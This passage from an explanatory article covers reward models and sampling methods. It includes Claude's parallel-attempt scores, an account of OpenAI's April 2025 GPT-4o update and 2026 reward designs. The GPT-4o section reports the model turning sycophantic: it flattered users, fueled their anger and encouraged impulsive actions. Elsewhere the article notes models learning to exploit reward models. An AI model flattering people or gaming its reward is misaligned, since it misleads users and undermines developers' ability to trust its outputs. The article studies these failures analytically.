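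The method also raised scores on other tests. Towards AI reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, an online review of the models, gives 3.7 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025) reports SWE-bench results for the next two models.

| Model and test | Standard score | With parallel attempts |
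|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench, 489 problems | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, SWE-bench, 500 problems | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-bench, 500 problems | 72.7% | 80.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 6.6 points when both scores are measured on the same 489 problems. The gain looks like eight points in a common comparison between the 70.3% and the model's ordinary SWE-bench score of 62.3%.

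For Claude 4, Anthropic first discarded any attempt that broke the software's existing tests, then had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. It didn't report the number of attempts or a separate result for each step, so some of the seven-point gain may come from the tests. The posts also don't describe the scoring models' training data. For questions with right answers, that data may have been correctness labels, as in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, instead of human preferences.

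Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet without parallel sampling. The company did not give a reason, but cost may be one. If all 256 samples used the full 64,000 tokens, a single question would take about 16.4 million tokens. At Anthropic's public price of $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet models, that would cost about $246, compared with 96 cents for one sample. Actual costs would be lower because the model usually stops before the limit.

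### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

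OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed in training. OpenAI fine-tunes its models by RL on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

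A small example with invented scores shows how a change in weights can do this.

| Reply | Primary signal | User ratings | Total, ratings weighted 20% | Total, ratings weighted 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Neither signal's score for either reply has changed, but the flattering reply now has the higher combined score. RL can turn this small difference into a large change in behavior. With β at 0.02, the ideal solution under the first weighting would raise the probability of the honest reply relative to the flattering one by a factor of about 55. Under the second weighting, it would instead raise the relative probability of the flattering reply by a factor of about seven.

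OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none that it required for release measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they could favor flattery just as the new reward signal did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

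OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all. With fine-tuning, an error in the reward becomes part of the model that everyone uses. Best-of-n would spread the error just as widely if every answer went through the same faulty selector. But it could make a flattering reply at most n times as likely, and the developer could stop using the selector without replacing the model.

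The incident is good evidence that a combination of rewards can fail in ways that standard tests miss. It doesn't show how much of the failure came from the user ratings, because OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its reward signals or any experiment that removed only the ratings. OpenAI also did not say whether it had trained a separate selector on the ratings.

### Reward systems in 2026

Developers now combine human preferences with other kinds of reward. When a problem has a known answer or code has tests, a program can often check the result. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the growing use of rubrics, lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the developer combines the verdicts into one score. That score depends heavily on how well the model judges.

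Three Chinese developers described their reward systems in 2026 technical reports: Z.ai in *GLM-5*, StepFun in *Step 3.5 Flash*, and DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts from 2025 don't reveal what those companies do with their current models.

| Model | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Judge models or other evaluation systems that mark answers right or wrong | Rules, models that output a score, and generative judges |
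| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules for logic, code and instructions; a model that checks science and maths answers | A selector that reasons before judging |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | The language model itself, guided by rubrics |

Z.ai combines several rewards for open-ended tasks because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Models that output a score are consistent and make training efficient, but the language model can more easily learn to exploit them. Generative judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. *GLM-5* presents these as lessons from experience and reports no measurements of each reward alone. Z.ai also trains on answers by human experts, because it found that optimizing only on model-written text tends to make answers wordy and formulaic.

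StepFun trains a selector on preference pairs, with a loss like the one for ordinary selectors. The selector compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer, reasons about them, and outputs a confidence that the new one is better. StepFun converts this confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses that as the reward. A win rate can't exceed 1, so once an answer easily beats the reference, exaggerating the features that the selector scores highly adds little reward. StepFun also penalizes excessive length and gives no reward to answers with invented citations or overconfident claims.

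A selector that writes out its reasoning can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. StepFun therefore trained its selector with a second model, MetaRM, which lowers the selector's reward when this happens. In a test with 200 steps of RL, the version with MetaRM did 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark. This is one of the few cases where a developer has published the effect of a single change to its selector.

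DeepSeek has stopped using selectors that output only a score. The language model that generates responses also judges them, and RL trains it in both roles together. DeepSeek says that this makes the scoring very robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it gives no figures to support these claims. The approach seems to conflict with a result in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, where a model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to improve by judging itself. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and may be a much better judge, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the conflict.

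Written judgments also slow training. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes models trained to carry out long tasks with tools, reports that computing these rewards has become a main bottleneck. StepFun scores 4,096 answers in each step of preference training. Scoring them would take about two GPU-hours at the 1.6 to 2.0 seconds per example that *C2* measured for reasoning selectors, although StepFun's own figure may be quite different.

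To save work, AgentOmnia's system sends each attempt to a rule-based check, a rubric judge or both, depending on the task. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the attempt instead. The system converts both kinds of reward to 0 or 1. This is simple, but many current RL algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same prompt. If all the attempts receive a 1, these algorithms can't learn which was best.

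### Whether checkable rewards are enough

*Where and What to Reward* (2026) offers a more controlled test than the developers' reports. Its experiments varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. With a verifier that only checked answers, open-ended quality stayed low whatever the source of the prompts. With a reward model, it rose as more of the prompts came from ordinary chat:

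| Training prompts, all with a reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions from many fields | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length. Both tests use a language model as the judge, so part of the rise may reflect preferences that the judge shares with the reward model.

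On maths and code, the model trained on chat prompts with the reward model did nearly as well as one trained on maths problems with a verifier. Most of the improvement on checkable tasks therefore did not require a reward for correctness. But the verifier could not replace the reward model on open-ended tasks, which may be why all three Chinese developers still use some form of learned judgment for those tasks.

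### Other uses of many samples

Rejection sampling also remains in use, sometimes without a trained selector. To teach Step 3.5 Flash to use tools, StepFun generated candidate sequences of actions, ran them in real software environments, and kept only those that worked, which produced more than 100,000 training examples. Meta used the same basic procedure for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but with a trained selector instead of an automatic check.

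StepFun also describes a method called Parallel Coordinated Reasoning, in which the model answers a question by making several attempts at once and then combining their insights into a better answer. This can produce an answer that none of the attempts contained, unlike best-of-n, which returns one of them unchanged. StepFun tested the method with four rounds of four attempts each and reported significant gains on reasoning, general and long-document benchmarks.
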